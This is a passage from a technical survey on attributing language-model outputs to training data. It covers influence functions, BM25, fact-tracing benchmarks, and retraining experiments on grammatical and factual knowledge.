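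An auditor has to decide how to treat near-duplicates before measuring their effect. If a passage appears in an e-book and in a review, the auditor can count the appearances as one text and remove them together, or count them as two, remove each separately, and find that neither removal has an effect. An auditor who chose the rule after seeing the results could make the same passage look essential or irrelevant.

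Confirming that a sentence has an effect far smaller than the noise would take too many training runs, so a ranking of such sentences based on a handful of retrained models would mostly reflect chance.

To check the last condition, an auditor can compare the effect of removing a group of candidates together with the sum of their separate effects. A group effect well above the sum indicates redundancy, and one well below it indicates joint dependence. Agreement between the two does not prove that the texts work independently, because redundancy and joint dependence can cancel out. With two copies of the sentence about Anna and Ben and one about Ben and Carla, the separate removal effects are 0, 0 and 1, and their sum equals the effect of removing all three. Only removing both copies together would show that the model also depends on the comparison between Anna and Ben.

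A model can learn something from a sentence only if it has learned the language from many other texts, so the last condition can never hold for the training data as a whole. It applies only to the candidates, with the rest of the training data held fixed.

| Condition | 50-token passage from the novel | Warsaw as the capital of Poland | "Himself" after "the boy hurt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and contrast | Clear: the probability of exactly these tokens | Clear once the auditor chooses a rival answer | Clear against "herself"; other contrasts test other knowledge |
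| Rule for near-duplicates | Possible, using a limit on differences in wording | Difficult, because sentences with little wording in common can state the same fact | No obvious rule, because the relevant sentences share a construction, not a wording |
| Effect above retraining noise | Likely if there is only one copy | Unlikely for one sentence | Unlikely for one sentence |
| Little redundancy or joint dependence | Only if near-copies are rare or count as one text | Fails because of redundancy | Probably fails on both counts |

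The grammatical example probably fails on both counts because the model has to learn both that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns and that a reflexive pronoun agrees with its subject. Many sentences can teach each fact, so sentences that teach the same fact are redundant. The two sets of sentences may still depend on each other, much like the two sentences about height.

### When the right unit is a group

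When a single sentence fails these conditions, a group may still satisfy them. For the passage from the novel, the natural group is every copy and near-copy. This works even if none of them contains the whole passage, as in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment with damaged copies. A group can also be defined by ownership. For example, a publisher might want to know the combined effect of its own copies, which could be zero if pirated copies remain in the training data.

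For Warsaw, the auditor can start by removing all the sentences that state the fact. If the answer doesn't change, other texts were enough for the model to learn it, and the auditor can also remove sentences that only suggest it. Removing a larger group is more likely to have a measurable effect, but it identifies the source less precisely. An auditor who removes every text about Poland learns only that the model's knowledge of the country came from somewhere in those texts.

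For the reflexive pronoun, it makes sense to remove each of the two sets of sentences separately, then both together. If removing either set alone destroys the preference for "himself", the model needs both, and the credit belongs to the combination. Dividing the credit equally between the sets would be a convention, as it was for the sentences about Anna, Ben and Carla.

However, abstracted knowledge can sometimes be traced to a single sentence rather than a group of training examples. Suppose that one biography states a person's birthday in one sentence, and no other document mentions it. A model that has also trained on questions about other people may be able to answer a question it has never seen by giving the date in entirely new words. Without the sentence, the model would have to guess, so the sentence's effect on the probability of that date compared with other dates should be well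 above the noise. The model also needed the questions about other people, but if the auditor is asking where the date came from, those are part of the fixed background, and the sentence can be credited with the answer.

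## Tracing facts to the documents that state them

If only one biography in the training data gives a person's birthday, a good attribution method should identify that biography when the model states the birthday. Fact-tracing benchmarks apply this idea to many facts and check how highly a method ranks the texts that state each one. The test takes little compute because it needs no retraining, but it assumes that a model learns a fact from the texts that state it, and the removal experiment in *TRAK* gave reason to doubt that.

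### Word search against gradients

Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned the language model mT5 on about 1.6 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They hid a name in each example for the model to fill in. They focused on facts the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, because it had probably learned those from the examples.

Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank. If the first text that states a fact is fourth in the method's ranking, the method gets ¼ for that fact. Its score is the average over all facts, with a maximum of 1.

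The comparison included BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. It gives rare words more weight, so a match on "Warsaw" raises a text's score much more than a match on "the". BM25 doesn't use the language model, yet it scored 0.78. The best method that did use the model combined gradients with the model's internal states and scored 0.68. That method also had an easier task, since it only had to rank a few hundred candidates that were certain to include the right texts.

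Akyürek and colleagues suspected two causes. The questions shared much of their wording with the Wikipedia sentences, which favours a word search. The model had also seen all of Wikipedia in pretraining, so it may already have nearly learned many of the facts. Fine-tuning would then have produced only small gradients, an effect the researchers called saturation.

To remove both causes, they invented 5,000 entities with names like "entity-3300", gave each several spellings, and varied the wording of the facts. The gradient method scored a perfect 1 and BM25 scored 0.88. Gradients can therefore identify the right texts when those texts are the only source of a fact and don't repeat the question's wording.

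### Influential texts that don't state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the test to pretraining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and traced 5,415 facts with a new influence method, TrackStar, which compresses each gradient, corrects it for curvature and scales it to a length of one. The correction also reduces the weight of whatever the test questions' gradients have in common, because earlier versions tended to pick texts that merely resembled the question's template. The compressed gradients for all 365 million training passages took up 87 terabytes, but the researchers had to compute them only once.

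Influence was measured as the rise in the probability of the correct answer after training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text. The table gives the average rise for each method's top ten texts.

| Texts searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
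| 365 million web passages | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| 365 million web passages | TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 was clearly better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer more. Even the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised that probability by only 0.52%.

The last column favours TrackStar, however, because the effect of one small training step depends mostly on how well the gradients of the text and the question align, and TrackStar ranks texts by a version of that alignment. Taking an extra step on a finished model is also different from leaving a text out of training. Still, the results show that a text can state a fact without strengthening it much in a model that has already been trained.

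The size of the search also affects the score. TRAK scored about 0.40 when Chang and colleagues ran it on the easier task of ranking the right texts among 300 others, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one name. Many of the rest were plausible influences. For the fact that Disneyland takes its name from Walt Disney, the top passage stated that Gerlaw City took its name from Robert Gerlaw. For the fact that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Others were noise, such as the advertisement for a gaming podcast that ranked first for Cadillac's origins in Detroit. Sindlinger and colleagues, using much smaller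 models, also found that most top-ranked sentences didn't state the fact, since at most 35% of the top ten contained both names.

TrackStar found passages that state a fact more often as the model got larger and trained for longer. It found them less often for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 such passages, which may well include the capital of Poland. Chang and colleagues think this is partly because the model learned these facts early, which left only small gradients at the end of training.

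### A benchmark that varies the training data

BM25 beats influence methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* argues that nobody could tell why, because the benchmarks differed in too many ways. Its own benchmark, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT, October 2026), uses invented facts and lets researchers change one property of the training data at a time.

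In the first of its two tasks, each fact is a made-up function that always returns the same made-up symbol. The researchers had one language model write documents about each function in seven styles, including tutorials and cheat sheets. They fine-tuned another, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, on these documents and then asked it to complete sentences such as "The output of f2(67) is". No document used that phrasing or the numbers in these sentences, so the model couldn't answer by reciting.

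In the second task, the model learns rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. One rule sends suitcases with a red strap to Birch and all other suitcases to Cedar, whatever their other properties. The questions use new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

If *N* documents state a fact, the score is the share of them that the method places in its top *N*. This measure is called recall, and a random ranking would score about 0.02. With 50 functions, the results were:

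| Method | 1 document per function | 50 documents per function | Average with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32 in any setting, while BM25 again scored 1.00. BM25 had an advantage on both tasks because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own set of property words.

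Redundancy may not explain the whole decline in the table. The researchers kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were 50. With fewer repetitions, each document may also have affected the model less.

The distractors are short lines such as "The output of g2(31) is v2", one for each ordinary document. They copy the form of the question and end in the correct symbol but describe a different function. Ranking them above the documents that state the fact counts as an error in the benchmark. It may not be an error if attribution is judged by causation, because a distractor might help the model answer by training it to complete this kind of sentence, as questions about other people helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

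### Why confident predictions have small gradients

*Elucidating the Design Space* traces much of the failure to the loss. Write *p* for the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and *s* for its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Then *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), so the usual loss on the token is

$$L \;=\; -\log p \;=\; \log\left(1+e^{-s}\right)$$

Its rate of change with *s* is

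$$\frac{dL}{ds} \;=\; -\frac{e^{-s}}{1+e^{-s}} \;=\; -(1-p)$$

The gradient with respect to the parameters is therefore

$$\nabla L \;=\; -(1-p)\,\nabla s$$

The factor 1 − *p* is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5, 0.01 at 0.99, and 0.0001 at 0.9999. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient.

The proposed fix is to use the gradient of the log-odds instead, which removes the factor 1 − *p*. A language model gives every possible token a raw score and then converts the scores to probabilities. If the raw score of the correct token rises, its log-odds rise by the same amount, whatever the value of *p*.

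For the second part of the repair, the researchers scored every token separately and averaged only the ten highest scores. The standard score averages over the whole document, but the documents are more than 200 tokens long and only a few tokens state the fact, so averaging over all of them weakens the effect of those few.

The two changes work best together. The table shows the recall of Grad-Dot with distractors and 50 documents per function. Grad-Dot compares gradients without correcting for curvature.

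| | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds gradient | 0.35 | 1.00 |

In six methods that can score individual tokens, the full repair raised average recall by 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 points (Grad-Dot). The standard version of TRAK compresses the gradient of the whole document at once, so it could use only the first change. Its average recall on the functions without distractors rose only from 0.36 to 0.37.

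The gains were smaller on the sorting rules, where EK-FAC's average rose from 0.19 to 0.55. This may be because the repaired scores depend heavily on tokens that match the answer. Each function has its own answer symbol, which narrows the search to a few documents, but "Cedar" and "Birch" appear in the documents for every rule. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between the tasks, and an auditor who doesn't already know the right documents has no obvious way to choose that number.

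Fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%, so the results may not carry over to models that learn new facts without losing so much other knowledge.

### What the repaired score estimates

The factor 1 − *p* belongs in an influence function because slightly reducing the weight of a text that the finished model predicts perfectly would change very little, even if the text was essential earlier in training. Without the factor, the repaired score no longer estimates the effect of that reduction, so it is justified only if it predicts the results of retraining.

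The researchers tested this by repeating the removal experiment from *TRAK* with a small version of mT5. They chose 50 facts, which are stated in 11,522 training examples, and removed that many examples in each test. Removing the examples that state the facts lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, and removing those selected by BM25 lowered it by 15. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC lowered it by 30 points with the original score and 46 with the repaired one. For TRAK, using the log-odds gradient increased the drop from 8 points to 40.

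These figures allow for chance differences between training runs because the researchers compared them with models retrained on the full data, which answered only 86% of the 50 questions correctly. *TRAK* had assumed a baseline of 100%, so the 12% and 34% drops it reported probably include some chance variation.

The puzzle from TrackStar therefore remains when tested with real retraining, but the influential examples weren't all specific to the 50 facts. Removing the examples selected with the repaired EK-FAC also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same kinds. The model must have learned from some of those examples how to answer a type of question, such as where somebody was born, and not just one answer.

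### Passages recited with near certainty

The vanishing factor should cause the most trouble when a model recites a text. If a model has a 50% chance of continuing a novel correctly for 50 tokens, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.986, so 1 − *p* is about 0.014. For a token with a probability of 0.3 in an unfamiliar text, the factor is 0.7, about 50 times as large. An unscaled influence score could therefore rank the novel below unrelated texts that the model predicts badly.

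The output being traced has the same problem. Its gradient comes mostly from the few words the model was least sure of, so the search would mainly look for texts that influenced those words. Scaling every document's gradient to the same length might help if the model had memorized the whole document. It would help much less if the recited passage were one page of a long book, because the book's gradient would come mainly from the pages the model had not memorized.

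This is an inference from the formula, and none of the fact-tracing experiments tests it directly. CATT traces single-token answers, which the models had to work out in a new wording. But its results with distractors come close to a test, because TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the documents that state the facts, which the models had memorized, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. As expected, TRAK ranked a distractor first for every question. With one document per function, dropping the factor raised TRAK's recall from 0.01 to 0.85.

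An exact-match search, such as OLMoTrace, needs no gradients, so it could still supply the recited passage as a candidate to test by removal.

### Ranking by support alone

For some purposes, it may be enough to find the document that best supports an answer. In *DataDignity* (2026), a Microsoft study, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier tried to do this without relying on shared words. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, consists of 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles. It includes paraphrases that keep an article's facts and "anti-documents" that cover the same topic but omit the facts needed for the answer. A method that only matches topics or names can't tell an anti-document from the real source.

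Li and colleagues tested nine language models under five conditions. One used plain questions, and the other four disguised them with techniques borrowed from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The researchers measured the share of supporting documents that each method ranked in its top ten. The best of seven existing search methods found 35.0%. The researchers also trained a ranking model on answers paired with right and wrong documents, including anti-documents. It found 52.2% and did best in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and condition.

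The trained ranker is better at identifying which document supports an answer, a task that Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. A method can therefore score highly on FakeWiki even if the texts it chooses have little effect on the model. BM25 chose such texts in the tests of TrackStar.

### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can get similar scores on a benchmark while choosing different documents, so Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods directly with one another in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods belong to four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and had every method score 1,000 random documents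 from each dataset.

Rankings from different families of methods correlated weakly, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Agreement within a family was moderate overall and strong only among the embedding methods. These patterns were similar across language models, so they are unlikely to be specific to one model. Some of the disagreement may not matter much, since most of 1,000 random documents have little to do with any particular output, and methods could order those almost arbitrarily.

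Schoenegger and Roth also took random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairs of methods from different families to exceed 65% had one method based on shared words and one based on embeddings. Even high accuracy doesn't always mean that two methods agree. If they ranked every pair in opposite ways, the predictor could learn to reverse the first method's order and be right every time.

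The researchers read some of the documents that each method treated as similar. BM25 had often matched instructions repeated throughout a dataset. Gradient methods had grouped examples by the kind of response they called for. Some of these groups contained both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, which share almost no words or subject matter.

This is a problem for the common shortcut of selecting candidates with a quick word search and then computing influence scores only for those. The search would probably discard a passage about Gerlaw City before any influence method could connect it to Disneyland. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing the search and the influence method from the same family. They also warn that someone who wanted a particular answer about an output's source could try several methods and report only the one that gave it.

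## Tests that retrain models without the evidence

When attribution methods disagree about which texts gave a model an ability, researchers can remove the texts that one method picked, retrain the model, and see whether it loses the ability. They can also start by removing the sentences they expect to produce the ability. If the retrained model loses it, they then check whether those sentences had high influence scores.

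Both versions need a way to recognize the relevant sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses the distinction between direct and indirect evidence from research on how children learn language. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) traces this distinction to Lisa Pearl and Benjamin Mis. Direct evidence for a construction is a sentence that contains it, while indirect evidence is a sentence that supports learning the construction without containing it. The distinction also works for facts, where direct evidence is a sentence that states the fact.

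### Learning a construction without examples of it

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is odd English because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked whether a model could learn such phrases without training on any. They used a collection of about 100 million words, roughly what a person might encounter while growing up. About 0.02% of its utterances contained such phrases, 2,448 in all. To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four faulty versions, such as one with the adjective and number swapped, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

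Models trained on the full collection passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the 2,448 phrases still passed 47%. The search might have missed a few phrases, so the researchers added 300 phrases in a wrong word order to the training data to see how much that many stray examples could teach. The results hardly changed.

They then removed other constructions. Models trained without phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural amount as a single thing, scored "a beautiful five days" as less natural. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text lowered the score less. But removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most closely related, had almost no effect. These removals mattered much less when the 2,448 original phrases stayed in, so the direct and indirect evidence were partly redundant.

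Abhinav Patil and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 on 15 grammatical phenomena, each time removing the direct evidence from a collection of Wikipedia text. The effects were generally modest, according to Dai and colleagues in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. Sindlinger and colleagues contrast these findings with a negative result in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, where researchers inserted made-up words into the training data instead of removing anything. Models learned how to use a new word with "herself" from sentences that showed the pattern directly, but not from sentences that showed it in a more complex form. The results may not conflict, because a made-up word appears only in the few sentences the researchers insert, while the words in "a beautiful five days" appear many times in the training data even if the phrase never does.

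### Letting influence scores choose the sentences

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help, but Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find candidates. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied Patil's 15 phenomena. The tests came from BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical.

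Influence functions need a measure that changes smoothly with the parameters, which accuracy does not. The researchers therefore used the margin *m*, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and gave each pair the loss

$$\ell \;=\; \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

This loss is the usual loss on a token with the margin in place of the log-odds, so pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right count most. Dai and colleagues averaged it over 307 to 462 pairs per phenomenon. A sentence's score therefore measures the sentence's influence on a general preference rather than on one output.

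They ranked all the training sentences by this score, set aside the direct evidence with hand-written filters, and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that were left, about 2.5% of the collection. They then retrained from the same initial parameters, with the remaining sentences in the same order, and tested the new model on pairs that had not been used in the ranking. They repeated the procedure for five sets of initial parameters.

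For all 15 phenomena and all five sets of initial parameters, accuracy fell further than it did when 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies were removed. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 when another phenomenon's indirect evidence was removed.

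Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect. In one control, the researchers used BM25 to pick 60,000 sentences that shared many words with the test pairs, again excluding direct evidence. Removing these sentences made little difference for most phenomena. Another control removed a random 60,000 of the sentences that do show the construction. Only five phenomena have enough of these sentences, and the table gives the average accuracy for those five, in percent.

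| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random sentences removed | BM25's choice removed | Direct evidence removed | Influential indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement in simple sentences | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Verb agreement across a phrase ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear") | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
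| Passive verbs | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Quantifiers such as "more than" and "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

The last two columns do not show that indirect evidence matters more than direct evidence, because the researchers chose the indirect sentences for their high scores but drew the direct ones at random. They also removed only 13% of the direct evidence for agreement across a phrase and 87% for agreement across a relative clause. A fairer comparison would remove the highest-scoring sentences of each kind.

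Some of the largest drops are also hard to interpret as lost knowledge. For sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55% to 6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the retrained models had come to strongly prefer the wrong sentence. One plausible reason is that removing the sentences that most favour one side of a contrast leaves training data tilted towards the other. The extra drops tended to be larger for phenomena the original models had learned badly, and Dai and colleagues accept that in such cases the removal may only have shifted preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates.

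### Where direct evidence ends

Direct evidence made up 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for one phenomenon and less than 19% for each of the other 14. These shares are low partly because ten of the phenomena have fewer than 60,000 direct sentences. The share also depends on the cutoff. For sentences like "There aren't many lights darkening", direct evidence was 1.2% of the whole collection, 15% of the top 60,000 and 90% of the top 100.

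The proportion also depends on the filter. One BLiMP test measures whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" in sentences where a relative clause separates the pronoun from its subject. Dai and colleagues counted a sentence as direct evidence only if it had such a clause, so "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was indirect. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same test but counted any sentence with a reflexive pronoun as direct. Some of Dai's other filters applied only to words on BLiMP's lists, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun because "products" wasn't listed.

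Even so, the indirect sentences were far from a random mixture. Where the researchers could make the comparison, these sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the matched random group. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than the random group did. Related phenomena also shared more of their evidence. Two of the phenomena involve agreement between a noun and "this" or "those" and differ only in whether an adjective comes between them. They had 38% of their indirect sentences in common, and removing the evidence for either one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

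### Checking whether influence finds the right sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues used filters to find sentences that directly showed a construction. They trained one GPT-2-type model with those sentences and another without them, and kept the test pairs that only the first model got right. They assumed that the first model's ability on those pairs came from the removed sentences, then checked how many of those sentences were among the ten with the highest influence.

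Their ranking used what they call the influence contrast. If *I*(*z*, *s*) is the influence of training sentence *z* on sentence *s*, the contrast for a pair with grammatical member *s*<sup>+</sup> and ungrammatical member *s*<sup>−</sup> is

$$\Delta I(z) \;=\; I(z, s^{+}) - I(z, s^{-})$$

A training sentence about an injured boy should influence "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself" about equally, so most of its influence cancels out when the two are compared. A training sentence with "himself" should influence the first sentence more.

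The table shows results for the largest training set, 5.6 billion tokens. The last column uses K-FAC, a simpler method related to EK-FAC, which performed best of three influence methods on all four constructions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Construction | Example pair | Accuracy with the direct evidence | Accuracy without it | Direct evidence in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
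| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 51% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75% | 50% | 30% |

Influence was best at finding direct evidence for "there" sentences, although the models mostly didn't need that evidence. It was worst for reflexive pronouns, where removing the direct evidence reduced accuracy to chance. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that a method finds evidence more easily when the model depends on it more. But four constructions are too few to establish a pattern, and the last column covers only the pairs that the second model got wrong, 69 out of 1,000 for "there".

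The "there" result is probably due in part to the filter, which caught only 78% of the relevant sentences in a manual check. If the construction is easy to learn, the sentences the filter missed may have been enough for the model to learn it. For questions, the filter caught 62% of the relevant sentences, and 38% of what it removed was irrelevant.

The drop for reflexive pronouns has a different weakness. The researchers removed every sentence that contained one, so the second model was trained without "himself" or "herself" and had no basis for choosing between them. The removal shows that a model needs examples of these words, but not which of the removed sentences taught it that the pronoun must agree with its subject. Misra and Mahowald's test avoids this problem because "beautiful", "five" and "days" all remained in other sentences.

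We can't learn much about agreement from the influential sentences either. When the top ten for a reflexive included direct evidence, about 96% of those sentences contained the same pronoun as the test sentence. This is partly a result of the contrast, because a training sentence such as "Anna taught herself" illustrates the same rule but also makes "the boy hurt herself" more likely, so it tends to get a low score. BM25 uses no information about the model, yet on the same contrast it found direct evidence for reflexives 100% of the time, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun.

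Most of the influential sentences that did not show a construction still shared a relevant feature with it, such as negation without a word like "anymore". An auditor, though, would ordinarily have only one output, with no ungrammatical version to compare it with. When the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence alone, the results were similar for "there" sentences and questions but much worse for the other two constructions, so the results for those two depend on the choice of contrast.

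### Facts have no clean set of sentences to remove

Sindlinger and colleagues' test requires a property to be distinguishable, so that a filter can find the sentences that carry it, and independent, meaning that the model learns it from particular examples rather than from interactions among many examples. They acknowledge that independence is an idealization. The four constructions met the requirements only approximately, and facts fell much further short.

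The facts came from BEAR, a benchmark that expresses each fact in three sentence templates and asks the model to choose among a set of possible answers. The researchers counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three. They kept facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, which left 3,221 facts for a model trained on Wikipedia and 601 for one trained on a broader collection. For every fact a model had learned, they removed every training sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, because Nadkarni and colleagues had found that removing just the sentences with both names only partly prevents a model from learning a fact.

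Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%, and by 3.7 points on the other collection. The Wikipedia drop was small partly because gains offset some of the losses. The full model got 659 facts right. The model trained without the evidence got 261 of those wrong, or 40%, but got 158 right that the full model had missed. The researchers had not removed any sentences for those 158 facts, so the gains must come from side effects of the removal, like the Prague example, or from chance. Chance could also explain some of the 261 losses, and finding out how many would require training a second model on the full data.

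The other 398 facts survived. Some of their evidence may have escaped the filter, for example in sentences that refer to a person only by a nickname. Common names also remained in many sentences that didn't mention the rest of the fact. A model that has often seen "Paris" may favour it as an answer to any question about a European capital, which can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question correctly without having learned the link between Paris and France.

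The influence scores are consistent with this. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's ten most influential sentences contained only one of a fact's two names, and 19% contained both. The highest share containing both names, for any method, was 35%, on the broader collection. Some of the single names came from fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers say this happened because they rescaled every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

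The 35% figure can be read as the method's accuracy only if we know that the sentences with both names taught the fact. The removal experiment doesn't establish this, even for the facts that the second model lost, because it took out many sentences with just one name, and some of the losses may be due to those. Yet when a sentence with just one name appeared in the top ten, the researchers counted it as a miss. The low score could mean that influence functions are bad at finding the sources of facts, or that they correctly found sources that don't state the facts.

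The sentences with both names may still have had an effect. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that an intervention can identify a cause even if there are other causes and removing it does not eliminate the behaviour. But if a model's answer depends on joint mentions, separate mentions and a general preference for common names, no filter can isolate a set of sentences that contains the fact. The independence requirement, which is one of the conditions for crediting a single sentence, then fails.

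### Why removing a group doesn't validate a single score

Dai's experiment gives good evidence that the 60,000 sentences mattered as a group, but hardly any about the score of a particular sentence. If the scores had been shuffled among those sentences, the researchers would still have removed the same group, and the retrained model would have been the same.

The result also doesn't show how the effect was distributed across the sentences. 6,000 of them could account for the whole drop, with the other 54,000 no more useful than random ones. Or the sentences could be so redundant that removing any one of them would change nothing. Dividing a 12-point drop by 60,000 gives an average of 0.0002 points per sentence, but it may be that no single sentence has that effect.

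The scores cannot supply the missing information either, because adding them up ignores interactions among the sentences, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out. Dai and colleagues use the scores only to rank sentences, and note that the experiment does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

For two phenomena, the researchers also removed only the top 20,000 sentences, which tests the ranking a little further. Removing that third of the group produced about 60% of the extra drop (5.4 of 8.6 points for one phenomenon and 1.9 of 3.2 for the other). The ranking may have put the strongest evidence first, or each further removal may do less damage once much of the evidence is gone. Removing only the last 20,000 would help to separate these explanations, though it would still compare groups of thousands of sentences.

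### Small models and single runs

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model for each condition and ordered the sentences differently in the full and filtered data. Their results for reflexive pronouns suggest how much these choices could matter. Removing the direct evidence raised accuracy by 3.6 points with 68 million training tokens, but lowered it by 2.7 points with 130 million, 44.2 with 1.3 billion and 25.1 with 5.6 billion. On the same BLiMP test, Dai's five models had an average accuracy of 59% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, although they differed only in their initial parameters. If Sindlinger's larger models vary as much, a drop of 25 points is probably real, but the exact figure is unreliable. Dai's results are more reliable, but all five models saw the data in the same order, so they don't show how much the order matters.

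Repeating training runs takes a lot of compute even at this size. Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 hours on H100 processors to train 275 models. Fitting and computing the influence scores took 190 hours on a different type of processor.

The largest models in either study had about 356 million parameters, and Olmo 3 trained on roughly a thousand times as many tokens as the largest of Sindlinger's training sets. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that a change in training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, so there is some reason to expect the general result to hold. But *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which they also cite, reports that the most influential texts for larger models share fewer words with the output, so the proportion of direct evidence could well differ in a large model.

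## Whether the spread of influence separates recall from abstraction

Influence scores take much less compute than retraining, so it would be convenient if we could tell from their distribution alone whether a model was reciting or using abstracted knowledge. One plausible hypothesis is that a recited output depends on a few training texts that share its wording, while an output based on abstracted knowledge depends on many texts that don't.

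### Concentration, overlap and sharing

Concentration is how much of the total influence on an output comes from the top few texts. The simplest measure is the share that belongs to the top text, or to the top 1% of texts. Another is the effective number of texts. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is text *i*'s share of all the positive influence, this number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^{\,2}}$$

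It equals 1 if one text has all the influence, and 10 if ten texts have equal influence. The table shows two invented outputs, each with scores for ten training texts.

| Output | Influence scores | Share of the top text | Effective number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 90% | 1.2 |
| B | 12, 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 12% | 9.8 |

According to the hypothesis, A looks like recitation and B like abstracted knowledge. But concentration doesn't show how much any text matters, because dividing all of A's scores by 100 wouldn't change either measure. And if B's ten texts were copies of one speech, counting them as a single text would reduce the effective number from 9.8 to 1.

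Word overlap is how much wording the influential texts have in common with the output. Researchers can measure it by the longest run of shared words or by BM25 scores. Sharing is how far two outputs depend on the same texts. Researchers can measure it by correlating the influence scores of all the training texts for one output with their scores for the other. Two answers that follow the same rule should share many influential texts, while two passages recited from different books should share few.

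### Larger models depend less on wording

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, was the first study of these patterns in large models. They computed EK-FAC scores for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, searching millions of pretraining passages.

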